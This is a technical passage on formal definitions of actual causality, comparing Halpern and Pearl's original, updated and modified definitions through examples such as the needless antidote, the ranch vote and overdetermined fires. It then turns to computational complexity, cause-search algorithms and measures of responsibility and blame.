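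Eiter and Lukasiewicz and, independently, Hopkins proved that under the original definition a cause is always a single event. Halpern later showed that the updated definition lost this property as a side effect of the change, so its users also have to check minimality.

The change may not have been necessary. In his 2014 paper on choosing models, Halpern shows that an extra variable also handles the loaded gun, and that one can always use the original definition by adding variables. Here the variable could be "B fires a loaded gun", which is 1 only if A and B are both 1. Its actual value is 0. If we suppose that B shot and C didn't, AC2(b) lets us reset this variable to 0. The prisoner then lives even though A loaded the gun, so the loading is not a cause. The same remedy worked for Suzy and Billy, with the same drawback that the modeller has to notice which step in the story is missing.

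### Why the modified definition needs no sufficiency clause

Under the modified definition, we may not suppose that B shot. As long as B doesn't shoot, the prisoner's death depends only on C, and changing A has no effect, whatever else we hold fixed. A's loading is not part of a joint cause either, because any group of actions whose change saves the prisoner must include C's shot, which is a cause by itself.

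The modified definition needs no sufficiency clause, because the clause would hold automatically. If w lists the actual values of the variables in W, AC2(bᵘ) requires φ to be true after we set X, some of W and some of Z to their actual values. Replacing a variable's equation with the value it already gives leaves every variable at its actual value. By AC1, φ is true in the actual situation, so AC2(bᵘ) is satisfied. The same argument covers AC2(b), which is a weaker requirement.

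Halpern and Pearl had already written in 2001 that the sufficiency clause is satisfied automatically if one freezes variables only at their actual values, but they thought this restriction would miss genuine causes. By 2015 Halpern was willing to accept the restriction's main consequence, that the two arsonists' matches are a joint cause and not two separate ones.

### An antidote to no poison

An assassin has a lethal poison but changes his mind at the last minute and does not use it. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. The victim drinks it and survives. Most people would say that the antidote did not cause the survival. Christopher Hitchcock based this case on one by Eric Hiddleston.

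Let PO stand for the poison, AN for the antidote and VS for the victim's survival. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so VS = max(1 − PO, AN).

| | PO | AN | VS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AN ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PO ← 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PO ← 1, AN ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original and updated definitions, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival. These definitions let us suppose that the assassin had poisoned the coffee, in which case survival would depend on the antidote. Sufficiency also holds, since a victim with the antidote survives with or without poison. The modified definition doesn't allow that supposition, so under it the antidote is not a cause.

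The bodyguard's antidote is still part of a cause of the victim's survival. The victim would have died if the assassin had poisoned him and the bodyguard had given no antidote, but he would have survived if only one of them had acted differently. The assassin's restraint and the antidote are therefore jointly a cause. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable, though he accepts that intuitions may differ and that an outcome everyone expected may not need a cause. If situations are ranked by how normal they are, the antidote can stop counting even as part of a cause.

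Halpern and Pearl describe a harder case to accept, in which a factory machine accidentally severs Fred's finger. Surgeons sew it back on, and a month later it works. Larry the loan shark might have been waiting outside to cut the finger off and throw it away, but he wasn't. If he had been, the accident would have saved the finger by sending Fred to hospital first. Under the updated definition, the accident is therefore a cause of the finger's working, unless the modeller rules out Larry's presence as too fanciful.

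Under the modified definition, the accident is not a cause, because Larry was not there. But the accident and Larry's absence together are a cause, since the finger would be lost if there were no accident and Larry were waiting. Halpern says that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his definition. Counting parts of causes as causes works for the arsonists' matches, but it also makes the antidote and the accident causes again, which the ban on false suppositions was meant to prevent.

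We cannot distinguish these cases by their equations alone. If we replace PO with a variable for the absence of poison, the equation for survival has the same form as BS = max(ST, BT) in the three-variable model of the bottle. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore give the antidote the same status as Suzy's throw in that model.

Halpern notes that an extra variable also deals with Hiddleston's example. We can add PN, for "the antidote neutralises poison", which is 1 only if PO and AN are both 1, and let the victim survive if PO is 0 or PN is 1. PN is actually 0, because there was no poison to neutralise. If we hold it at 0 and add the poison, the victim dies, so the absence of poison is now a cause by itself and the antidote is not part of one. The witness, in which the coffee contains both poison and antidote but the antidote does not work, is as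 strange as Billy's accurate rock failing to hit an intact bottle.

### A switch that matches no other

In Brad Weslake's example, a lamp has three switches, each set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. The left switch is at 1, and the middle and right switches are both at −1, so the lamp is on. The left switch seems to have nothing to do with it.

Moving the middle switch to 0 would put all three in different positions and turn the lamp off, so the middle switch's position is a but-for cause of the lamp being on. The same is true of the right switch. The left switch makes no difference while the other two match, and under the modified definition it is neither a cause nor part of one.

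Under the original and updated definitions, the left switch is a cause because of a match that did not actually occur. If the middle switch were at 1, the lamp would be on because the left and middle switches matched, and moving the left switch to 0 would turn the lamp off. AC2(bᵘ) is satisfied because the lamp is also on when the middle switch is in its actual position and the left switch stays where it is.

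Halpern tells another story with the same equation, in which the lamp is on if at least one of the three positions is empty. With three switches and three positions, this happens exactly when at least two switches match. In this story, the lamp is on because no switch is at 0, and the left switch contributes by being in a different position. It therefore seems reasonable to call its position a cause.

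The modified definition gives that answer only if the model has more variables, such as one for each position that represents whether it is empty. In the actual case, only position 0 is empty. If we move the left switch to 0, position 0 is no longer empty but position 1 is, so the lamp stays on. If we also hold fixed that position 1 is not empty, the lamp goes off, so the left switch is a cause.

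Halpern explains that the modified definition requires a variable whose actual value shows the causal connection, and the model with only the switches and the lamp has no such variable. That model therefore gives the right answer for Weslake's story and the wrong one for the story about empty positions, so a modeller who uses it has in effect chosen Weslake's story.

### Two voters who backed the loser

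Adams beats Baker by 17 votes to 2. Under the original and updated definitions, each of Adams's 17 voters is a cause of her victory and neither of Baker's voters is. Jonathan Livengood pointed out that if there is a third candidate, Clark, who gets no votes, Baker's two voters become causes of Adams's victory.

To see why, suppose eight of Adams's voters had chosen Clark. Adams would still win, with 9 votes to Clark's 8 and Baker's 2. If one of Baker's voters had also chosen Clark, Adams and Clark would have tied at 9, so in the supposed election Adams's victory depends on that person's vote for Baker. Sufficiency also holds, because returning any of the eight votes to Adams only increases her lead.

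Under the modified definition, no single vote caused the result, since one changed vote leaves Adams far ahead. Any eight votes for her are a joint cause, although Halpern gives the number as ten. If eight of her voters switch to Baker, he wins by 10 votes to 9. If only seven switch, Adams keeps ten of the nineteen votes and wins however the others vote.

The same arithmetic rules out Baker's voters. Any group whose change would make Adams lose must include at least eight of her own voters. Changing the votes of any eight is enough, so by AC3 a larger group that also includes one of Baker's voters is not a cause.

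People who vote for a losing candidate can still be causes of the outcome. If Adams gets 4 votes, Baker 3 and Clark 2, each Clark voter is a but-for cause of Adams's win, because if that voter had switched to Baker, Adams and Baker would have tied.

Under a more unusual voting rule from Clark Glymour and colleagues, the modified definition misses a cause that Halpern himself would include. Five people on a ranch, a₁ to a₅, vote on whether to go on a round-up (1) or stay by the campfire (0). If a₁ and a₂ agree, their choice wins. If a₂ to a₅ all vote against a₁, a₁'s choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides.

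| a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | a₅ | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a₁ and a₂ agree (what happened) | round-up |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | majority | campfire |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a₁ is alone | round-up |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | majority | campfire |

All five votes, including the three against the round-up, are causes of it under the original and updated definitions. Under the modified definition, only a₁'s vote is a cause by itself. Halpern's intuition is that a₁ and a₂ both caused the round-up, since it happened because they agreed. In the last row, a₂'s vote also forms a joint cause with a₃'s vote against the round-up, which is hard to defend.

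Halpern fixes this by adding a variable for each of the three rules, which records whether the rule applies and what result it gives. If we then hold fixed that a₁ was not alone and change a₂'s vote, the majority decides and everyone stays by the fire, so a₂'s vote is a cause. Because a₂'s vote now meets the definition by itself, it no longer forms a joint cause with a₃'s vote.

### Every part of a cause was a cause before

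In all these cases, the modified definition removes causes that the older versions allowed and adds none. More generally, Halpern proves that any event that is a cause or part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause by itself under both the original and the updated definitions.

If two events, X₁ = x₁ and X₂ = x₂, are a joint cause, they satisfy AC2, so the outcome no longer occurs when we change them to x₁′ and x₂′ while holding some set of variables W at their actual values w. To show that X₁ = x₁ was a cause by itself under the older definitions, we suppose that X₂ has changed to x₂′.

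1. The necessity clause AC2(a) holds. On the supposition that X₂ is x₂′, with W at its actual values, changing X₁ to x₁′ removes the outcome.
2. For the sufficiency clause AC2(b), put X₁ back to x₁, keep X₂ at x₂′, and return any other variables to their actual values. Suppose that the outcome did not occur. Then changing X₂ alone, with only actual values held fixed, would remove it. X₂ = x₂ would be a cause by itself under the modified definition, and the pair would fail AC3. But the pair is a cause, so the outcome must occur.
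3. The updated clause AC2(bᵘ) also covers cases where we make only part of the supposition. If that part includes the change to X₂, the argument in step 2 applies again. If it doesn't, every variable has its actual value, and the outcome occurs by AC1.

When there are more than two events, the argument treats the changes to all the others as suppositions. For a single event that is a cause by itself, the old witness still works, and sufficiency holds automatically.

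Under the modified definition, the antidote and the absence of poison are a joint cause. We can test the antidote alone under the older definitions, but we do so by supposing that the poison was there.

The converse of the theorem is false. The left switch and Baker's voters are causes under both older definitions but not even part of a cause under the modified one. For single events, the updated definition is also at least as strict as the original, because AC2(bᵘ) includes AC2(b). The versions therefore form a series in which each allows everything the stricter ones allow:

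| Event | But-for cause | Modified: cause by itself | Modified: cause or part of one | Updated (2005) | Original (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C shoots the prisoner | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Suzy throws (five-variable model) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bodyguard adds a needless antidote | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Left switch is at 1 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| A loads B's gun | no | no | no | no | yes |

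### How hard it is to check a cause

Dropping the sufficiency clause also makes it easier to check whether something is a cause. Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by how hard they are in the worst case. A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it.

A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that you can check quickly, such as a witness. Halpern shows that checking whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. He does this by turning a logic puzzle into a question about causes. The puzzle is to find true or false values for the variables X₁ to Xₙ that make a given formula true.

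The model has a variable X₀, which is 0, and variables X₁ to Xₙ, which copy it. The outcome Y is 1 only if X₀ is 1 and the formula is true, so Y is 0. To test whether X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0, we change X₀ to 1. The other variables also become 1, except those we hold at 0, so choosing which to hold fixed is the same as choosing which variables in the formula are false. X₀ = 0 is a cause exactly when some choice makes the formula true, which is when the puzzle has a solution. A fast general test for causes would therefore solve every such puzzle fast, which no known method does.

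For a group of events, we must also check AC3, which requires that no smaller group has a witness. If AC3 fails, a smaller group and its witness give a short proof of this, so checking AC3 is in co-NP. The class D₁ contains questions that combine one from NP with one from co-NP. For example, to show that the largest set of people at a party who all know each other has exactly ten members, we have to find ten such people and also rule out a larger set. Checking a cause of any size under the modified definition is D₁-complete.

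The older definitions are harder to check because of the sufficiency clause. Even if we are given the right supposition, we still have to confirm that the outcome survives for every subset Z′. We are asking whether some choice works against every reply, as when a chess player asks whether some move wins whatever the opponent does next. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂, and Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved that checking a cause under the original definition is Σ₂-complete. Under the updated definition, a cause can consist of several events, so checking one combines a Σ₂ question with a minimality check of matching difficulty. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved that this combined problem is complete for the corresponding class, D₂.

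### Searching for causes by computer

These results concern the worst case, so programs could still do well on many models. Until recently such programs were rare. Ibrahim and colleagues translated the definition into forms that standard logic and optimisation solvers can process, but their methods need the full equations, work only with yes-or-no variables and look for a single cause.

Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, set out to find all the causes of an outcome, even in models with random noise or more than two values per variable. Their basic algorithm starts by changing one variable at a time. It then adds changes or holds variables fixed, keeping only the most promising combinations at each step. Once it has found a cause, it ignores larger groups that contain that cause. The algorithm needs a way to find out what would happen under an intervention,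 such as a simulator, but it doesn't need the model's equations. For each problem, the user also has to design a rule of thumb for how close a combination comes to removing the outcome.

A second algorithm works backward from the outcome through the diagram of direct dependencies between variables. In the bottle example, it first finds that Suzy's hit is a cause, then moves back to her throw and tests it with the same variable held fixed. In its exact form, the algorithm provably finds all the causes and nothing else.

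The main test was a computer-security model in which several attackers try to get hold of a master key. With ten attackers, the model has 113 endogenous variables. For a single candidate event, an exhaustive search would have to try holding fixed each of 2¹¹¹ sets of variables, which is more than 10³³. The backward search found the full set of causes in about 1.2 seconds, using roughly 60,000 runs of the model. It took 0.15 seconds with five attackers and 0.02 seconds with two. It needed 56% to 99% fewer runs than the basic algorithm.

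Reyd and colleagues also generated 300 random models with five to ten variables, small enough that an exhaustive search could find every cause. The exact versions of both algorithms got all 300 right, with a median of 938 runs for the backward search and 1,342 for the basic one. The basic algorithm needed fewer runs when every cause was a single event. When they limited it to eight combinations per step and five steps, the median fell to 200 runs, but it found exactly the right causes in only 63% of the models. The limited version can be fast despite the NP-completeness result because it sometimes misses causes.

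Adding false links to the diagram only slowed the backward search, but removing up to one true link per variable cut its success rate from 100% to 40%, and removing up to two cut it to 14%. Noise also makes it necessary to run the same intervention many times. In the security model, concentrating the repeat runs on the doubtful cases cut the number of repeat runs by up to 37%.

The security model suits the backward search because its structure limits how many combinations can remove the outcome. Reyd and colleagues know of no causal model of a real system with known actual causes, so nobody has yet been able to test the algorithms on one. The algorithms also cannot handle continuous variables, such as temperature, unless the user first divides the range into steps.

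## Two acts that would each have been enough

The forest fire described earlier needed both the match and the lightning. Now suppose the forest is so dry that either one alone would have burned it down. Only the equation for the fire changes, from FF = min(L, MD) to FF = max(L, MD), so there is a fire if at least one of L and MD is 1. As before, the arsonist drops his match, lightning strikes and the forest burns.

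This is overdetermination, in which two or more events occur, each is enough for the outcome, and none stops another from producing it. Suzy's rock broke the bottle before Billy's could, but the lightning did not stop the match from starting a fire.

| | MD (match) | L (lightning) | Fire, if it needs both | Fire, if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MD ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
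| L ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MD ← 0, L ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### One joint cause in place of two causes

If we take away the match, the lightning still burns the forest. Apart from the fire itself, the only other variable we could hold fixed is L, and the forest still burns when L is held at its actual value of 1. The match therefore fails AC2, the necessity requirement, and the lightning fails it for the same reason. If we take away both, there is no fire, so the pair satisfies AC2. Because neither event satisfies AC2 alone, the pair also satisfies AC3, the minimality clause. Under the modified definition, the match and the lightning are one joint cause of the fire, and each is part of that cause.

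Under the original and updated definitions, each is a cause by itself, because we may suppose that the other did not happen.

When an outcome needs two acts and both are performed, each act is a separate cause of it. The pattern is reversed when people fail to act. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) describes a plan that succeeds only if a team performs two tasks. If the team skips one task, that omission causes the failure. If it skips both, the two omissions are a joint cause, because performing just one task would not have made the plan succeed. If the plan has n tasks and the team performs none of them, the cause consists of all n omissions.

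### Whether the arsonist caused the fire

The modified definition distinguishes the two fires in the table, whereas the older definitions count the match and the lightning as two causes in both. The distinction is useful to anyone who wants to prevent the next fire, because stopping the arsonist would have prevented the first fire but not the second. Halpern counts this distinction as an arguable advantage of the modified definition, and he grants that calling each event a cause is an arguable advantage of the older ones.

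The drawback of the modified definition is that a man who set fire to a dry forest is only part of a cause of its burning down, and few people would describe him that way. Halpern translates the everyday "cause" as "part of a cause", which makes the arsonist a cause again but also makes the bodyguard's needless antidote a cause.

Philosophers disagree about whether each overdetermining event is a cause, as individualists hold, or only the events together are, as collectivists hold. Pearl's first definition, in 1998, separated "actual" from "contributory" causes. The 2001 and 2005 versions lost that distinction, but the modified definition partly restores it by distinguishing causes from parts of causes.

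Andreas and Guenther (2022) defend an individualist analysis. They set aside the information about whether the effect occurred, then ask whether the effect will occur given the candidate cause. The match counts as a cause because dropping it is enough for a fire. They argue that accounts like Halpern's, which rely on dependence under special conditions, solve overdetermination and preemption with a strategy that fails in other cases.

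In the forest example, the dispute is largely about words, since anyone who knows the translation can convert one verdict into the other. The dispute matters more when someone contributes to a harm but does not count as even part of a cause.

### Two companies and one river

Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Halpern asks which of the companies caused the deaths if the lethal amount is 120, 80 or 50 kilograms. The table assumes that either company could have dumped nothing.

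| Lethal amount | Modified definition | Original and updated definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B are each a cause | A and B are each a cause |
| 80 kg | A is a cause, B is not | A is a cause, B may be one |
| 50 kg | A and B are a joint cause | A and B are each a cause |

If the lethal amount is 120 kilograms, neither company's load is lethal by itself, so each company is a but-for cause, as in the fire that needed both match and lightning. If the lethal amount is 50 kilograms, either load is enough, as in the second fire.

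If the threshold is 80 kilograms, A's load is enough to kill the fish and B's is not. Without A's pollution, the river contains 60 kilograms and the fish live, so A is a but-for cause. Without B's pollution, the river contains 100 kilograms and the fish die, and holding A's load at its actual value doesn't change that. The two companies are not a joint cause either, because A passes the test alone. B is therefore not part of any cause, although it put more than a third of the poison into the river.

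When it takes 80 kilograms to kill the fish, the older definitions count B as a cause only if company A could have dumped an intermediate amount, from 20 kilograms up to just under 80. If A had dumped 50, for example, the fish would have died with B's pollution and lived without it. If A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, B is not a cause. Halpern is not sure what the right answer is. He says that the law would typically call B a contributing cause, and he asks whether B's status should depend on how much A could have dumped.

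The modified definition has a similar problem, which Dyrkolbotn's *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) shows with two poisoners. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given him nothing, she is a but-for cause of his death and Jane is not part of any cause. But if Julie's only alternative was to give him half a dose, Jane becomes part of a cause. Bob would still have died if Julie had given him half, because Jane gave him the other half, so both women would have had to act differently to save him.

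The same thing happens in the river example. If company A could not have dumped less than 20 kilograms, A is no longer a cause by itself, and the two companies are a joint cause. B can become a cause under the older definitions because A had more options, and part of a cause under the modified definition because A had fewer, even though A's options seem to have nothing to do with what B's pollutant did to the fish.

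Dyrkolbotn varies the amounts to answer the possible objection that Jane's half dose was unnecessary. If Jane gives 1% of a lethal dose and Julie gives a whole one, many people would not call Jane a cause, but they would if she gave 99%, even though Julie's dose would still be enough by itself. Anyone who wants to accept both judgments has to say how much poison makes someone a cause, and no percentage is an obvious threshold.

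He also replaces Julie with two people, Mary and Mia, who each give 99% of a lethal dose. Bob receives nearly two and a half lethal doses, so Jane's half dose is a smaller fraction of the total than before. Yet Jane becomes part of a cause, because removing her dose and Mary's would have left Bob with only 99% of a lethal dose. Mary's and Mia's doses together would have been enough to kill Bob without Jane's, just as Julie's dose was.

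Dyrkolbotn blames the minimality clause and proposes requiring proof of preemption. An event that would have made the difference had some of the known causes been otherwise should count as a cause, unless a variable that is not itself a cause shows that the event was blocked. For Billy's throw, that variable is BH, whose value of 0 means that his rock never hit an intact bottle. Nothing in the river model shows that company A's pollutant stopped company B's from working, so B would count as a cause. Jane's 1% would count too, which Dyrkolbotn accepts because he takes a cause to be anything that contributes to the outcome.

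His last example is harder to dismiss as a dispute about small amounts. Jane gives Bob a full lethal dose of poison, and June and Julie each give him an antidote. One antidote would have saved him, but two together act like a dose of poison, and he dies. Bob would have lived if either June or Julie had held back, so each is a but-for cause. If Jane had held back, the two antidotes would still have killed him, so under the modified definition Jane, the only person who gave him poison, is neither a cause of his death nor part of one. The updated definition gives the same result, while the original counts her as a cause.

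### Recording how the fire started

Extra variables can turn part of a cause into a full cause. An anonymous reviewer of Halpern's paper suggested adding three to the second forest fire, which record how it started:

- LO = min(L, 1 − MD), for "lightning only"
- MO = min(MD, 1 − L), for "match only"
- LM = min(L, MD), for "lightning and match together"

The forest burns if LO, MO or LM is 1, so FF = max(LO, MO, LM). The fire occurs in the same circumstances as before.

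| | L | MD | LO | MO | LM | FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L ← 0, MO ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the lightning, the match alone would have started the fire. In the actual case, the match did not start it alone, so we may hold MO at 0. If we then remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is now a cause by itself. The match is also a cause by itself, because we can hold LO at 0 in the same way. Halpern holds both LO and MO fixed in his proof, though one is enough.

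He thinks the definition should give this result. A modeller who includes these variables indicates that it matters how the fire came about. The forest would still have burned without the lightning, but in a different way. The three variables could also represent the fire's intensity, if the match and lightning together made it burn harder. He thinks the same defence applies in that case.

Halpern then considers a modeller who cares only whether lightning was responsible and adds MO but not the other two variables. The equation for the fire becomes FF = max(L, MO). Holding MO at 0 makes the lightning a cause by itself. The match is no longer part of a cause, because MO is already 0 and removing the match changes nothing. All three versions of the definition agree on this model. Halpern calls this a feature too, since the structure of the model reflects an interest in the lightning alone.

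This second defence is much weaker. The model with MO has the same equations as the one for Suzy and Billy, with the lightning in Suzy's place and the match in Billy's. A defence lawyer could use it to argue that the arsonist had no part in causing the fire, and every statement in the model about when the forest burns would be true. In the bottle case, BH records whether a second rock struck the glass, which a witness could have seen. MO only restates that there was a match and no lightning. The definition has no rule for telling these two kinds of variable apart, so the modeller has to notice when a redescription is used as if it were evidence.

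### A machine that counts the votes

Ned Hall's H-account, a stricter relative of Halpern and Pearl's definitions, has a problem when a model includes an intermediate step. It requires a causal path from the candidate cause to the outcome, a series of variables in which each depends on the one before. We may set variables outside the path to any values. With those values fixed, the outcome must depend on the candidate cause, and every variable on the path must keep its actual value when the candidate cause has its actual value.

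Hall's account works well in the simple model of the second fire. The path from the lightning to the fire contains only L and FF. If we suppose there was no match, both variables keep their actual value of 1, and the fire depends on the lightning. The account therefore counts the lightning as a cause, and the match too by the same reasoning.

The trouble appears in the earlier case of the two voters and the machine that records their total, M. One vote makes a difference to the result only if we suppose that the other voter voted against. That supposition lowers M from 2 to 1. Because M lies on the only path from either vote to the result, neither vote is a cause on the H-account.

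It is hard to believe that installing a counting machine could stop the votes from being causes. According to Halpern, Pearl's 1998 definition fails on the same example.

Under the modified definition, the votes are a joint cause with or without the machine. Holding M at its actual value of 2 guarantees that the measure passes, so M does not turn either vote into a full cause. The result changes if we replace M with two yes-or-no variables, one for "exactly one vote in favour" and one for "exactly two". The first is actually 0. If we hold it there and change one vote, both variables are 0 and the measure fails, so each vote becomes a cause by itself. Whether a vote is a cause or only part of one therefore depends on how the model represents the total, even though both models contain the same information about the count.

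### Degree of responsibility

A winning voter in an 11–0 election seems less responsible for the result than one in a 6–5 election. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) quantifies this difference. It defines an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we have to change before the outcome depends on the event. If the event is not a cause, its degree is 0.

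They used the original definition of 2001, which allows such changes. The version for the modified definition, as Alechina and colleagues state it, counts the events in a cause together with the variables held fixed. The degree of responsibility of X = x for φ is 0 if X = x is not part of a cause of φ. Otherwise it is 1/k, where k is the smallest value of

(number of events in the cause) + (number of variables held fixed)

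across all causes that include X = x and all their witnesses.

In a 6–5 election, each vote for the winner is a but-for cause. The cause contains one event and we hold nothing fixed, so k = 1 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 election, at least six voters would have to switch for the winner to lose. Any six votes are a joint cause, again with nothing held fixed, so k = 6 and each of the eleven voters has degree 1/6. The 2004 formula also gives 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6, because five other voters must switch before a given vote is decisive.

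| Result | Smallest cause that includes a given vote for the winner | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | that vote | 1 |
| 11–0 | six votes | 1/6 |
| 17–2 | eight votes | 1/8 |
| 1,001–0 | 501 votes | 1/501 |

The two formulas can also give different results. In the five-variable model of the bottle, we show that Suzy's throw is a cause by holding BH at its actual value. Chockler and Halpern count only variables whose values change, so Suzy's degree is 1. The later formula also counts BH, so k = 2 and her degree is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern also get 1/2 if they forbid the odd situation in which Billy's accurate throw misses an intact bottle. Billy's degree is 0 on both formulas.

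Counting the variables held fixed makes the measure less sensitive to some modelling choices. In the simple model of the second fire, the lightning is part of a joint cause of two events and has degree 1/2. When we add the three variables for how the fire started, the lightning is a cause by itself with one variable held fixed, and its degree is still 1/2. Each of the two voters also has degree 1/2 however we record the total. But adding MO alone still lowers the match's degree from 1/2 to 0.

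It also means that Suzy's degree depends on throws that played no part in breaking the bottle. If a third child had thrown a rock that would have arrived after Billy's, we would have to hold two variables fixed, and her degree would fall to 1/3, even though she would have broken the bottle in the same way.

The degree does not measure the size of a contribution. If the lethal amount is 50 kilograms, companies A and B each have degree 1/2, even though A dumped 40 kilograms more. The degree also does not reflect how many causes an event belongs to. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out this limitation in a study of agents who act over many steps. Suppose a safe opens if the manager turns a key or if three clerks all enter their codes, and all four people do their part. The manager and at least one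 clerk would have had to refrain to keep the safe shut. The manager therefore belongs to three joint causes and each clerk to only one, but all four have degree 1/2.

Engineers can use the measure to test fault tolerance. If a system meets a requirement in three separate states, each with degree 1/3, it will still meet the requirement after any two of them fail. A component with degree 1 is a single point of failure. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure also qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

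Computing the degree of responsibility can be harder than checking whether something is a cause. Alechina and colleagues study models whose equations use only "and" and "or". If the outcome also has this form, a computer can check whether something is a cause in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Computing the degree of responsibility is NP-complete even in these models, because it requires finding the smallest cause. If the equations use only "and", both tasks are easy.

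### Degree of blame

Calculating a degree of responsibility requires all the relevant facts, which an agent deciding what to do usually doesn't have. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by the probability the agent assigned to each. This is the sum of dr(M, u) × Pr(M, u) over those situations, where dr(M, u) is the act's degree of responsibility in model M and context u.

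In their example, Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely before she throws. The table gives her degree of responsibility in each situation under the 2004 formula and the later one.

| Situation | 2004 formula | Formula for the modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Billy has already broken the bottle | 0 | 0 |
| Billy throws extra hard and both rocks hit together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Billy throws, but Suzy's rock hits first | 1 | 1/2 |
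| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of blame (average) | 5/8 | 1/2 |

An agent's degree of blame can differ completely from his degree of responsibility. Suppose one of the ten marksmen fired the live bullet but was certain that his rifle held blanks. His degree of responsibility is 1, but his degree of blame is 0. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had the live bullet has a degree of blame of 1, even though he did not cause the death.

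A court may not want to excuse the first man so easily. Chockler and Halpern note that we can compute blame from what the agent believed, what he should have believed, or what he believed after seeing the result. Legal theorists have considered all three relevant to responsibility.

The average can also assign some blame to company B, which is not a cause under the modified definition when the lethal amount is 80 kilograms and A dumps 100. Suppose B's managers thought A equally likely to dump 100 kilograms or 40. If A dumps 40, the fish would survive without B's 60 kilograms, so B's degree of responsibility is 1. B's degree of blame is therefore the average of 0 and 1, or 1/2. Halpern expects that reasonable assumptions about the polluter's uncertainty will usually give it some blame. But if B's managers knew exactly what A would dump, their degree of blame is 0, which seems too lenient because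 they still chose to pour poison into a river they knew was already lethal.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, though they accept that moral judgements need both. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner 2018) bases an agent's degree of blameworthiness on how much the act raised the probability of the outcome, according to the agent's beliefs, compared with an alternative. The degree is lower if the alternative required a sacrifice. If a man could have saved a friend only by giving up his own life, doing nothing made the friend's death much more probable, but his blameworthiness can still be close to 0 because he would have had to die to prevent it.

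Overdetermination affects the two measures differently. Suppose the arsonist in the dry forest could have kept his match in his pocket without giving anything up, and consider how likely he thought lightning was.

| Arsonist's probability of lightning | Degree of blame | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the second row, he thinks his match is equally likely to be one of two sufficient events, which would make his degree of responsibility 1/2, or the only one, which would make it 1. His degree of blame is the average, 3/4. His match raises the probability of a fire from 1/2 to 1, so his blameworthiness is 1/2. In the last row, he is sure the forest will burn anyway, so his blameworthiness is 0. If two arsonists are each sure the other will drop a match, neither is blameworthy by this measure for the fire they start together. Degree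 of blame handles this case better because it includes joint causes, whereas blameworthiness considers only what one agent could have changed.

### Weights and shares

Recent work has altered the formula 1/k in several ways. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) starts from a similar measure, 1 divided by the size of the smallest cause that includes the factor. It then adds a version that takes into account how far the original scenario must change to prevent the failure, which a count of variables ignores.

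*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* defines its score as a weighted average over many possible causes and sets of variables held fixed, instead of searching for a smallest witness. The analyst chooses the weights, which can reflect how ordinary the circumstances were. For example, one person might drop a lit match beside a fuel pump and start a fire. Another might drop a match two hundred feet away, where it lights the tail of a passing squirrel that runs to the pump and starts a fire. The match is a cause of the fire both times, but the second person seems less responsible, and a suitable choice of weights lowers his score.

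Under certain conditions, the framework's score is above zero exactly when the factor is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. The score can be estimated by random sampling, but this may miss a cause whose witnesses are rare. The analyst needs a trained probabilistic model of the whole system, and analysts who choose different weights can give the same person different scores.

The degrees are still not shares of a whole. They add up to 6 in the 6–5 election, where six voters each have degree 1, and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing harm caused by groups of artificial agents, applies the modified definition to the messages the agents sent and to messages they should have sent but didn't, such as an order to halt. It assigns each party the highest degree of any of its messages, and makes explicit that the figures for different parties need not add up to one.

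Other measures divide responsibility into shares. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) splits it among two exposures and background factors, with shares that always add up to one. The right split for a patient depends on how that patient would have responded to each combination of exposures, which nobody can observe. The method therefore averages the split over the possible types of patient, weighting each type by its probability given the evidence.

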